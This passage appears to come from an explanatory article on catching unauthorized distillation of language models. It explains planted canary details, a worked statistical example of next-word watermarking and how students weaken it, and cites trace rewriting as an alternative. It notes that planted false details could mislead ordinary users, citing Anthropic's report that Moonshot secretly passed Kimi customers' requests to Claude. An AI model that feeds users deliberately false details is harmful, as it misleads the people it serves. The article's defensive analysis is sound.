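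An AI company could do something similar by planting a harmless, arbitrary detail in the answers it sends to suspicious accounts. If it picks the detail at random from a million possibilities, a model with no connection to those answers has a one in a million chance of reproducing it. If it also leaves a record of its choice with somebody independent beforehand, nobody can accuse it of searching for a coincidence afterwards. And because ordinary customers never receive the detail, it is unlikely to reach other labs through the web. (The suspect could still sell or publish the answers, so a marker in one lab's model would not prove that this lab had opened the accounts.)

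A watermark is a fainter mark spread over everything the teacher writes. Suppose a program secretly divides the possible next words into two halves at every step and makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Ordinary text uses words from the favored half about 50% of the time, and a student that has picked up a little of the bias might use them 51% of the time. In 10,000 words, that is 100 more than expected, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 50, so the result would not be convincing. In a million words, the excess is 10,000 against a typical chance difference of 500, which is too large to put down to chance.

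Rawat and colleagues point out that a watermark only works for someone who controls the teacher, and that a student's training can often weaken or remove it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the provider instead rewrites the teacher's reasoning to protect the model. The published accusations against the Chinese labs rest on account records, not on any such markers.

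Even a perfect marker would prove only that the answers reached the training data, not how much they helped or that taking them was illegal. Rural's four invented entries proved that Feist had copied, but the Supreme Court ruled for Feist in 1991 because copyright does not cover a plain list of names and numbers.

Planting false details could also mislead ordinary users, a risk that the directory publishers hardly faced. According to Anthropic, Moonshot has secretly passed Kimi customers' requests to Claude, so a false detail meant for Moonshot's training data could end up in the answer to a customer's question.
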